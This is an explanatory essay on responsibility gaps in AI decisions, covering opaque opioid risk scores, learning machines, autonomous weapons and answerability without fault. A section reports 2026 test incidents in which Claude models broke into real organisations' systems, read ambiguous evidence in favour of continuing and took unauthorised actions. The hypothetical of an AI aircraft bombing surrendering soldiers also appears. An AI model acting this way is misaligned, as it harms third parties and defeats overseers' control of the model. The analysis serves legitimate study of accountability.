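# Responsibility Gaps in AI Decisions, and Whether a Human Can Accept Accountability for Opaque Recommendations

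## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision based on an AI's advice?

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers now discuss these gaps mainly in connection with artificial intelligence, because many people help build and use an AI system, and possibly none of them understands or controls what it does in a given case. One proposed remedy is for a person to willingly accept accountability for the system's output, even though nobody can explain that output to her. Whether this can work depends partly on what accountability means, and partly on what a person must know and control before others may hold her accountable.

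Suppose a doctor is treating a man in severe pain after an operation and plans to prescribe an opioid. Software in the hospital's records system rates his risk of overdose as high and advises her to withhold the drug. It gives no reasons, and she has no way of getting any. She follows the advice. The man was at low risk, and he spends weeks in pain that the drug would have eased.

KFF Health News, in *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, reported that Elizabeth Amirault went to an Indiana hospital in severe pain in August 2022. By her account, a nurse practitioner told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Narx Scores come from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product that rates patients' risk from their prescription records. The company did not share the formula behind its overdose rating, and it holds that its tools should never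 replace a physician's decision. Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), in *Paths Forward for Clinicians*, cite a study that compared the scores with a standard questionnaire on substance use and found a false positive rate of 17%. That figure is rough, because the study used one year of data from two states and relied on patients' self-reports. Still, a clinician who acts on enough high scores will eventually refuse a patient who was never at much risk.

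### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the man asks who is responsible for those weeks of pain. He could mean at least four things, and the doctor's position is different for each.

Someone who asks who is responsible for a decision may only want to know who caused the outcome. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count a person as causally responsible for an outcome if her contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for it. This test is broad enough to include a doctor who acts on an AI's score, the engineers who decided what counts as a high score, and the managers who bought the software. Meeting it does not establish that any of them is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason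 to expect, and it is doubtful that she is to blame for it.

Blameworthiness is a further matter. A blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame, which includes feelings such as resentment and actions prompted by them, such as reproaching her. On most accounts this requires fault. Porter and colleagues hold that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect of her. The doctor would be blameworthy if, for example, she accepted advice that any competent colleague would have questioned.

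Answerability is a less demanding form of responsibility. It is the obligation to explain a harm to those entitled to ask, and duties such as apology and prevention may follow. The man can ask why she refused him the drug, and she owes him a reply even if it shows that she did nothing wrong. It is harder to say what she could tell him beyond that the software advised against it, and some philosophers think she has no adequate answer without an explanation of the advice.

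Finally, someone who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. To win compensation in common-law countries, a patient usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the doctor owed him a legal duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused his harm. Criminal liability usually also requires a mental element such as intention or recklessness. Strict liability requires no intent, recklessness or negligence, and under vicarious liability an employer pays for an employee's wrong. So the law can hold people liable whom nobody would blame, and Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that people can also be morally accountable without being legally liable. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, describes a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which physicians bear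 responsibility both when they follow harmful AI advice and when they ignore helpful advice.

The doctor also holds a post, which gives her duties before anything has gone wrong. Someone who agrees to sign off on a system's advice has plainly taken on duties, but it is much less clear that she has taken on blame. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI comes close to saying that whoever holds the post must carry the blame, since it asks that responsibility and liability for AI-based decisions "always ultimately be attributable" to people according to their role. Porter and colleagues argue that a role is necessary for blame or liability but not sufficient, because a system can behave in ways that no one expected without any role-holder having done wrong.

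Authors use the word "accountability" in different senses. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use it to mean blameworthiness and praiseworthiness, and distinguish it from answerability. Habli and colleagues treat it as a synonym of moral responsibility. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, define it most broadly, as responsibility for one's choices, answerability to someone entitled to ask for reasons, and exposure to sanctions, including moral blame. This report also uses the term broadly, to mean owing others an answer for a decision and being open to blame or sanction for it. A person can owe an answer without deserving blame, so it matters which part of accountability someone means.

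### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for an action. One is the control condition, which requires suitable control over what happened. A bus passenger who stamps on someone's foot meets this condition, but one who is thrown onto it when the bus brakes hard does not.

The other is the epistemic condition, which requires that she knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and its moral significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, and had no reason to think otherwise, it seems wrong to blame him, even though he pressed it freely.

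The encyclopedia distinguishes four things John may need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. The doctor's ignorance of these is rather narrow. She knows that she is refusing the drug, that the man will stay in pain, and that she could prescribe it instead. But partly because the advice is opaque, she does not know that her refusal protects him from nothing, which is what makes it wrong.

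Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight has to be. Some require John to have believed that Mary might break an arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. The second standard is far easier to meet with unpredictable software, because its users often know that it will sometimes do harm, even when they cannot predict what harm or to whom.

Habli and colleagues apply both conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 features from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, for four hours at a time. As of 2020, its developers had evaluated it only on past records. A clinician using such a system would decide whether to give the dose, and would meet both conditions for that choice. But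 she would not control how the system arrived at the dose, and could not be sure that it gave weight to what she thinks important. For instance, some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

She could catch that mistake, but Habli and colleagues see a wider problem, which is that both her options are unattractive. She can take the time to form her own view of the right treatment, in which case the software adds little, or she can accept the advice blindly and have even less control and knowledge than before.

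Ignorance does not always excuse a mistake. If John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning that the button starts the treadmill, his mistake would be his own fault, and most philosophers would hold him indirectly responsible for Mary's fall and blame him for it. A person is directly responsible for an act when she meets the conditions for responsibility as she performs it, and indirectly responsible when an earlier fault of hers left her ignorant or out of control. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car by the time he hits someone but was in control of himself when he started drinking.

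The same reasoning could apply to the doctor. High-risk flags are wrong in patterns that clinicians can learn. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients whom prescription data marked as "shopping" for doctors and pharmacies had cancer, which takes several specialists to treat. A doctor who skipped the training session that covered this would be indirectly responsible for refusing such a patient. The reasoning could also apply to the engineers and managers. They never saw the man or his score, so any responsibility they bear for the refusal would have to be indirect.

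Tracing cannot establish responsibility, however, if there was no earlier fault. If the doctor attended every session and read everything the hospital gave her, her ignorance about this man was not her fault. Some philosophers limit tracing further by requiring that the person knew she was doing wrong at the time of the earlier act.

### Opaque advice and the human in the loop

A recommendation is opaque when the person acting on it cannot find out or understand the grounds for it. Sometimes this is because the method is secret. The opioid risk score NarxCare is proprietary, so Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild it from its technical specifications and ran their versions on prescription and insurance data. Between 1% and 32% of the patients those versions flagged were true cases, against a reported benchmark of 75%. Outsiders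 cannot tell whether the real score performs worse than its reputation or the reconstruction lacks something that makes the real one work.

In other cases the information exists but the user lacks the expertise to understand it. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software unsuited to the post. Because she was poorly trained, she does not know this, and she will sincerely give reasons for her ranking that no one should accept.

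Some models are too complex for anyone to follow. Baum and colleagues give the example of artificial neural networks, whose internal representations do not correspond to concepts a person could identify, so even the developers cannot understand how they work. Publishing every number inside such a network would not help the doctor understand it.

The reasons a doctor may not understand an AI's recommendation differ in who could have done something about them, even if they may all feel the same at the bedside. A company can disclose its formula and a hospital can train its staff, so if they don't, someone may be to blame for the doctor's ignorance. If nobody can follow how a network reaches its recommendation, the main earlier choice left to question is the choice to use it.

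The software discussed so far only makes recommendations, but other systems act without waiting for a person to decide. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) considers an AI agent that issues prescriptions itself, and asked clinicians how they would divide liability for it among five parties. They assigned more to organisations than to individuals, except where the agent had referred the decision to a clinician. In those cases the clinician had agreed with the agent and documented why, and respondents assigned her slightly more responsibility when the agent had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence. Clinicians could be wrong about who is responsible, but their answers suggest that they see a real difference between a colleague who made the final decision and one whom the system never consulted.

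A person who receives a system's recommendation and makes the final decision, as the doctor does, is a human in the loop. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself unless the human stops it. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 was on the loop, because the car drove itself and the driver's task was to intervene in an emergency. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a paper on military AI, adds the human off the loop, who is absent from the process.

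A human in the loop is what Baum and colleagues call a candidate for direct responsibility, because she knows about the recommendation and makes the decision. She may still not meet the conditions for responsibility. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that these arrangements are prone to failures outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating her. Time pressure is an obvious example. Porter and colleagues think it unfeasible to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, even if her job requires it.

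### Harm without fault

The standard example of a person who does harm without being at fault comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the child darted out suddenly and that the driver was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. People would rightly blame him if he had been drunk or reckless, but there is nothing to criticise in his driving.

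Yet Williams expected the driver to feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel. The driver is sorry not only that the child died, as a bystander can be, but that he killed the child, and he may feel something close to self-reproach even though he accepts that he drove well. How other people should treat him is also a puzzle. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, argues that they should look for responses that take seriously what he did without blaming him, and turns to tort law and restorative justice for ideas.

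The doctor's position may be much like the driver's. If she had good reason to trust the software, checked what she could and saw no sign that it was wrong about this man, she caused his pain but was not at fault. But unlike the driver, who had no warning of the child, she knew she was acting on advice whose grounds she could not see.

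## Why might no one be responsible when an autonomous system causes harm?

The doctor at least decided to refuse the drug. When a system acts without waiting for anyone to decide, it is harder to find a person who controlled what it did. Philosophers first argued for responsibility gaps with such systems in mind. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* and concluded that armies should not use them.

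### Machines that keep learning

According to Matthias, an operator who switches on an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for what its manual describes it doing in normal use. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does anything else. Candles rarely come with a manual, but everyone knows what they do, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, while the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

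This arrangement fails if nobody can list in advance what the machine will do. One of Matthias's examples is software that runs the elevators in an office tower and learns by trial and error, so that it can adapt when, for example, a conference fills one floor for a week. It will sometimes make mistakes as it learns. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the software had changed since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait.

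Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had suitable control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so its programmer and manufacturer cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Its operator cannot do so either, because the machine is too fast or too complex to supervise, or has information that she lacks.
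4. Nobody else has more control than these people.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give these machines up, since nothing simpler can do their work, and so the gap will widen.

The first premise holds only for direct responsibility, as the drunk driver example shows. So the argument works only if nobody was at fault earlier either, and Matthias meets this condition by assuming that the programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly.

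The second premise is more plausible, and it does not depend on learning alone. An engineer can read and correct the rules in an expert system, but she can only test how a neural network behaves. If the network keeps learning in use, even those tests go out of date. Later writers have emphasized opacity and complexity more than learning, because a network that stopped learning before its release can still surprise its makers.

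But the premise is about particular cases, and people can often predict how well a machine will perform overall. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. That conclusion seems hasty. A surgeon who knows only an operation's complication rate can't tell which patients will suffer, but she can decide whether the risk is worth taking, and she is responsible for that decision. Matthias nearly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

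That leaves harm from a machine that people designed well, described honestly and had good reason to use. Is it any different from an ordinary accident? Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is responsible, and society bears the cost. He thinks learning machines will make such cases far more common, which may be true. But more accidents would not by themselves create a responsibility gap, since it hardly seems necessary for someone to be responsible for a lost vehicle.

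### A weapon that kills prisoners

Sparrow's example does seem to call for it. An aircraft under the control of an AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. His argument can take this form:

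1. It is permissible to use a kind of weapon only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The only candidates here are the programmer, the commander who sent the aircraft, and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, because she could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
4. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine whom the machine would attack.
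5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

The first premise concerns whether a gap would be bad, which is a separate question.

Sparrow's case for the third and fourth premises rests partly on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, no one else is responsible for what it does. The principle is false as stated, because someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin could have refused. The premises must therefore rest on the claim that the programmer and commander could not foresee the attack, and then Sparrow faces the same difficulty as Matthias. If the commander knew there was a serious chance that the aircraft would attack prisoners, she is responsible for sending it. If the chance was tiny and the mission important, she may be blameless, but in the same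 way as an officer whose well-aimed shell goes astray. Schieman, in a preprint on the same argument, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

The fifth premise is about punishment, which Sparrow thinks makes sense only for something that can suffer. He places the machine in a "grey area", where it is independent enough to excuse the people around it but not enough of an agent to be responsible itself. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the aircraft really acts for its own reasons, it begins to seem blameworthy. Otherwise, it is more like a dangerous dog, whose unpredictability does not excuse its owner.

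The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, a name that covers only punishment. Even if there is nobody to punish, someone may still owe the soldiers' families an explanation. Sparrow himself thinks that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened.

He also accepts that requiring a person to approve every decision to use lethal force would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as the pace of battle increases. Matthias makes a related point about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist. If an expert were there to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Neither asks what happens if the person approving a decision cannot tell what it is based on. That person controls the decision, so any gap in responsibility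 must come from what they do not know.

### Was somebody careless earlier?

Many people's first reaction to these arguments is that somebody must have been careless. *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, a 2023 student essay by Rao, develops this reply for weapons that have a fairly specific task, no mental states and no human approving each attack. Engineers already know the main ways these systems fail, such as pursuing a badly specified goal or mistaking civilians for soldiers. Rao argues that developers can be responsible without predicting exactly how or why a weapon will fail, if it fails in a known way that they had not ruled out with enough confidence. A manufacturer would likewise be responsible if it sold an untested missile that hit a hospital because of a targeting fault. Officers who did not audit the weapon, and governments that did not regulate it, may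 be responsible too.

I think this reply deals with most of the cases that make the gap seem alarming. Sparrow's argument requires that it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, so Rao needs only to show that it is usually possible. Rao accepts that freak accidents will remain, and compares them to a gun that misfires.

The reply leaves two problems. First, it doesn't establish how much testing is enough, and with new technology there may be no settled standard of care for judging a developer. Second, the fault doesn't match the harm. The engineer who skipped a test was careless, but she did not decide to kill prisoners, and it would be wrong to blame her as though she had. If someone should be blamed for the bombing as a deliberate killing, finding a careless engineer is not enough.

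### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that other kinds of responsibility besides blame can also be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
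| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's AI system, which outsiders find hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers or managers look only at a system's technical benefits |

Moral accountability, as they use the term, is close to answerability. Matthias and Sparrow argue mainly for a culpability gap, but the man who spent weeks in pain may be facing a moral accountability gap if nobody can tell him why the software rated him as a high risk.

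The gaps also have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better training could make managers more alert to the harm their software might do, which would help with active responsibility, but the doctor would still have no explanation to give. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. A large bureaucracy with simple software can produce them, and bureaucracies did so long before AI.

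### Many hands

When an autonomous system causes harm, so many people may have contributed to the outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The older name for this is the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens described in government and other large organisations. Sometimes one person was at fault but outsiders cannot find out who, which is a problem of evidence. There is a real responsibility gap only when each person did their own part reasonably well and the parts combined badly.

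Many people and organizations have a hand in automated driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the person in the car, its manufacturer, the companies that supply its software and machine learning, other drivers whose data trained the software, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that every responsibility gap in AI is a familiar kind of problem. Either it is a case of many hands, or the people and machines involved form a collective agent that may itself be responsible, as some philosophers think a company can be.

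Suppose one woman designs, trains and releases a learning machine by herself, and it then does harm that she could not have predicted. Matthias's argument applies to her just as it applies to a large company, so his problem is not simply the problem of many hands. But it is much less tempting to say that nobody is responsible in her case. She is the obvious person to ask about what happened, even if she took every reasonable precaution. This suggests that much of the worry comes from the number of people involved, and that someone may have to answer for a harm without having been at fault.

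### Too many people to ask

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that people can be responsible for harm without being at fault, and concludes that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. The responsibility he means is answerability, not blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault. A lorry driver who accidentally kills a child is answerable, since he caused the death and all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. He may answer briefly, by telling the parents what happened, acknowledging his part in it and assuring them that he was driving carefully. If he shows that he took due care, he escapes blame, whereas under strict liability in law he would still be liable.

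The doctor also meets both conditions, because she contributed to the man's pain and had a duty to guard against needless suffering. On this view, she must answer to him even if she made no mistake.

Kiener's book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the driver's case as the "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. Roughly put, the driver was not at fault, which suggests that he is not morally responsible for the death. Yet he owes the parents something that a bystander does not, and it is natural to think that he could owe it only if he were responsible. Kiener resolves the paradox by arguing that the driver is responsible, because being answerable is a way of being morally responsible.

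His argument for this builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a mother has reason to take her children to the beach today and cannot, she has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener thinks the driver's duty to guard against accidents persists in the same way. He can no longer save the child, so the next best thing is to answer to the parents. Dismissing the death as bad luck would disrespect them and harm them further.

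The weak point in Kiener's argument is that the mother did not do what she had reason to do, while the driver did everything his duty required. Kiener must therefore say that the driver still failed in some sense, because his precautions did not achieve their aim. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. One could also agree that the driver owes the parents an explanation but deny that this makes him responsible for the death. Kiener calls his view the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it.

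If Kiener is right, many people can be answerable for a single crash. He imagines that Carol designs software that makes a car speed up on clear roads, but it occasionally mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, and both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. On this view, Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. Responsibility is not "cut up, like a pie", a phrase Kiener takes from Michael Zimmerman, so adding more people does not leave less for each. The size of Carol's contribution may affect the strength of her obligation to answer, but not whether she has one. The same applies to the car's testers, designers and safety consultants.

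The victims cannot question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks it would help if someone came forward and took responsibility, which raises the question of whether a person has the power to do that.

Kiener's account does not close every responsibility gap. A person is answerable only for the kinds of harm she had a duty to guard against, and it is hard to see how anyone could have such a duty for a kind of harm that no one could have imagined. The account also allows for cases in which people are answerable but nobody is to blame. Kiener challenges critics to explain why anyone would still need blame once people were answering for the harm they caused.

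### A theorem about groups of people and AI agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that gaps are unavoidable in some groups of people and AI agents. They suppose that each member of the group, human or artificial, receives a share of responsibility for every type of outcome, and they lay down four axioms:

- **Attributability.** A member has a share only if its actions made a causal difference to the outcome.
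- **Foreseeability Bound.** A member's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, one model diagnoses a patient, another recommends a treatment, and a doctor reviews the recommendation and sends new information back to the first model. Each AI agent has an autonomy score from 0 to 1. The score is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how much of what it believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs.

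Let *a* be the lowest such score in the loop, and *n* the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop has some outcomes to which no member can assign a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a*, so the shares cannot add up to more than *n*(1 − *a*). The fourth axiom requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. With three members it is two-thirds. The score is lower than that in their hospital example (0.175) and their financial trading example (0.621), so the theorem does not rule out a full allocation in either. If the trading score rose to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. They chose these numbers for illustration, and their 3,000 simulated groups test whether the formula behaves as derived, not whether it fits real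 organisations.

The first axiom is reasonable for blame, although the law violates it when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong. The third axiom is also reasonable, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

The second axiom is much harder to accept. If a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger, the chance of a death is one in six. If the gun fires, he is not just one-sixth responsible, because he foresaw a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. The fourth axiom treats responsibility as a pie to be divided, a view Kiener rejects. It also rules out accidents for which nobody is responsible, such as the loss of the vehicle on Mars.

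These two axioms also conflict when no AI is involved. Suppose a careful driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone on a given trip, she does hit someone, and nobody else contributed. The second axiom limits her share of the responsibility to a thousandth, but the fourth requires her to bear all of it. So the conflict cannot show that the autonomy of AI agents is what makes accountability impossible. It also undermines Tibebu and Shemtaga's further claim that an acceptable allocation always exists below the threshold.

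The step from autonomy to foresight is also doubtful. The formula implies that if every AI agent in the loop is fully autonomous, no member can foresee the outcome at all. But a doctor who has no idea what a system believes may know from its record that it is wrong one time in ten. And because AI agents can receive shares, an allocation could satisfy all four axioms and still assign most of the responsibility to software, which would do little to help a patient who wants to know which person to ask. The theorem draws attention to feedback loops, where it is hard to separate one contribution from another, but it does not establish that anyone's responsibility has disappeared.

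### The test incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access. In the most damaging incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. As with Sparrow's bombing, a person who knowingly did the same thing could expect to face charges.

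These incidents are a poor example of a responsibility gap, though, because people made several mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Neither knew that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic accepts that either firm might have prevented the incidents by checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left out the safeguards that come with its released models.

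Nobody had predicted how the models would respond to signs that their targets were real. In July Anthropic said they had mostly believed what the instructions told them. By September it had concluded instead that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted way to succeed.

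This kind of behaviour was foreseeable, although the particular combination probably was not. Anthropic had described milder versions in earlier models and does not regard the incidents as a new type of failure. By Rao's standard, this was a known way of failing that the company had not ruled out. The precaution that failed also did not depend on predicting what the models would do, because people seal off a test in case a model does something they have not thought of. Failing to foresee the behaviour is therefore a weak excuse for leaving the test unsealed.

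It is harder to say which individuals were at fault. Two firms were involved, and staff at each may have reasonably believed that the other had checked the connection, which is a small-scale case of the problem of many hands. On Kiener's account, people at both firms owe the affected organisations an answer whether or not they were careless, because they contributed to the intrusions and had a duty to guard against them. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. This commits the company to preventing a repeat, but it does not amount to accepting blame. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating what happened.

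A separate incident comes closer to the case Matthias had in mind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. No faulty connection was to blame. The Institute still chose to give the model access, and whether that choice was reasonable depends on what the testers could have known about the risk.

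When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over exactly to real systems, but anyone who gives such a model the same opportunity again will find it difficult to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

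## Would it be bad if no one were responsible?

If some AI systems cause harm for which no one is responsible, it is not obvious that the lack of responsibility makes the harm worse. Nobody is responsible when lightning kills a walker, and few people think this makes the death worse.

If AI is different, having someone responsible must provide something that would otherwise be missing. Philosophers have suggested four things: a reason for people to take care, justice for the victim, someone to punish, and respect for those harmed. A person who accepts accountability for a system's output closes the responsibility gap only if doing so provides whichever of these is missing and worth having.

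### A reason to take care

The most practical worry is that people will be careless if nobody can fairly blame them. Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who uses software to choose among job applicants. If others can blame Herbert for a discriminatory rejection, he has a reason to think before following the software's advice. If only the developer could be at fault, the companies that use the software could apply it carelessly for as long as it stayed on the market.

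Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that a responsibility gap never protects a careless person. As Rao also argues, such a person can be at fault without having foreseen the particular accident. It is fair to blame her, make her pay and, if necessary, punish her. So if gaps exist, they arise only when everyone took due care, and there is no need to deter people from taking due care.

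This answers the worry about Herbert, who is careless if he follows the advice without thinking. But it works less well for new technology, which may have no settled standard of care. Königs admits that people will then sometimes receive more or less blame than they deserve, and a developer who expects to get away with too little testing has less reason to test more.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, a published reply to Königs, Champagne objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does. When a product malfunctions, people usually infer that its manufacturer was negligent, but an autonomous robot can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. He compares it to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction, so that it would be hard to blame a police officer for where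 one of them went.

It would be much easier to blame whoever issued the gun. Champagne more or less accepts this, since he suggests that companies should either not release such robots or publicly accept the consequences beforehand. If so, people can be careless in deciding to release a robot, as Königs says.

The law can also give people a reason to take care without finding anyone to blame. Under strict liability, a company would pay for all the harm its system did, so it would gain from any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Insurance could weaken this incentive, unless the insurer charged careless companies more. Redesigning the system would reduce the danger directly, but someone needs a reason to pay for it. These incentives depend on the cost of harm falling on someone who can prevent it, whether or not she is to blame.

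### Justice for the victim

In another version of the example, Herbert's company lets the software reject applicants by itself, and the software ranks April last because she is a Black woman. Baum and colleagues compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, the two women are in the same moral position. This seems wrong, because many people helped build and use the system that harmed April, while nobody caused the disaster. Baum and colleagues think April should be able to blame someone and demand an admission of wrongdoing, an apology and amends.

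The two cases do seem different, but the difference may not be blame. Suppose an investigation finds that everyone who worked on the software took due care and could not have detected the bias. They could fairly tell April that they did nothing wrong. She could still ask the company why it used this system on her application and what it will do now, while Berta has no one to ask such questions about the disaster.

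Baum and colleagues agree that it would help if someone were answerable, but think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. That is plausible if a person discriminated against her, but if nobody did, her wish for someone to resent does not make anyone deserve resentment.

Even Berta may have someone to question. Zargar and Babaii, in *Responsibility Gap in AI*, point out that societies have dealt with harm from natural forces by creating roles whose holders have the knowledge and power to prevent it. If Berta lost her home in a flood, she could ask the official in charge of flood defences why they failed. The official did not cause the rain, but her job makes her the right person to ask. April could have someone like this too, even if no one was at fault.

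People can be owed compensation even when no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, discuss Mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose regulators reasonably decide that the drug is worth having if no more than one patient in a thousand hallucinates. The manufacturer may still owe compensation to patients who hallucinate, even though it was right to sell the drug. Baum and colleagues also allow that a responsibility gap may be acceptable if the people affected are compensated for having no one to hold responsible.

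The company could pay April compensation without explaining why the software rejected her. An investigation might find the reason, and a redesign could protect later applicants. But neither would give her an apology, which has to come from someone connected with what happened. An apology from a stranger hired by the company would mean little.

### Someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, is concerned with the desire to see a culprit suffer. His argument is roughly this:

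1. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. The robots do not deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental capacities.
4. Their makers often do not deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent.
5. So people will look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

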